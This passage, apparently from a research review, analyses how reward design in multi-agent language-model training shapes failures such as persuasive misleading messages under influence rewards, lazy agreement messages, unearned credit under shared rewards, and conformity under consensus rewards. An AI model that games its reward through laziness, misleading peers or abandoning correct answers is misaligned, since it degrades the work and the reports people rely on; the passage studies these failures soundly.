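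Influence is also an imperfect measure of effort. If the reasoning agent checks the planner's working and confirms it, blocking the confirmation may change little, because the working is still in the prompt. But a persuasive mistake can have a large influence. Dr. MAMR's influence reward doesn't depend on whether the next message is better, so the method relies on the final-answer reward to discourage misleading messages. MAPoRL and UMAD avoid this problem by rewarding influence only when peers' answers improve.

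### Which failures come from which reward?

Individual rewards give an agent no direct incentive to help its peers, because they score only its own answer. Shared rewards also count its peers' answers, so they can give it credit it didn't earn. Suppose Agent A can turn a wrong answer into a correct one by writing a long solution that lowers its reward by 0.4 points. If it is rewarded for its own correctness, it gains 0.6 points overall. If it is rewarded for the average correctness of three agents, it loses about 0.07 points unless its solution also helps a peer.

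Laziness can occur under either kind of reward. Agents in Qiao and colleagues' IPPO baseline also drifted into short messages of agreement, although they received no influence reward. ReMA's planner and reasoner don't each give an independent answer, so we can't tell from its results what would have happened if each agent had been rewarded for its own.

Whether agents are pushed to conform depends on which shared reward a developer chooses. A reward for average correctness still gives an agent credit for being right when all its peers are wrong, while a reward for correct consensus gives it nothing unless enough peers agree with it. An agent trained only for consensus could learn not to defend a correct minority answer, but agents in the *COSAC* experiment had no chance to defend or abandon one.

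MAPoRL's cumulative and influence-aware rewards would allow a cleaner comparison. Both score the current answer the same way and spread the rest of the reward over the same later turns. For those turns, the cumulative reward uses the agent's own scores, while the influence-aware reward uses the average of the whole group. Training one set of agents with each reward, from the same starting model and with no bonuses, would show what rewarding agents for their peers' answers adds.
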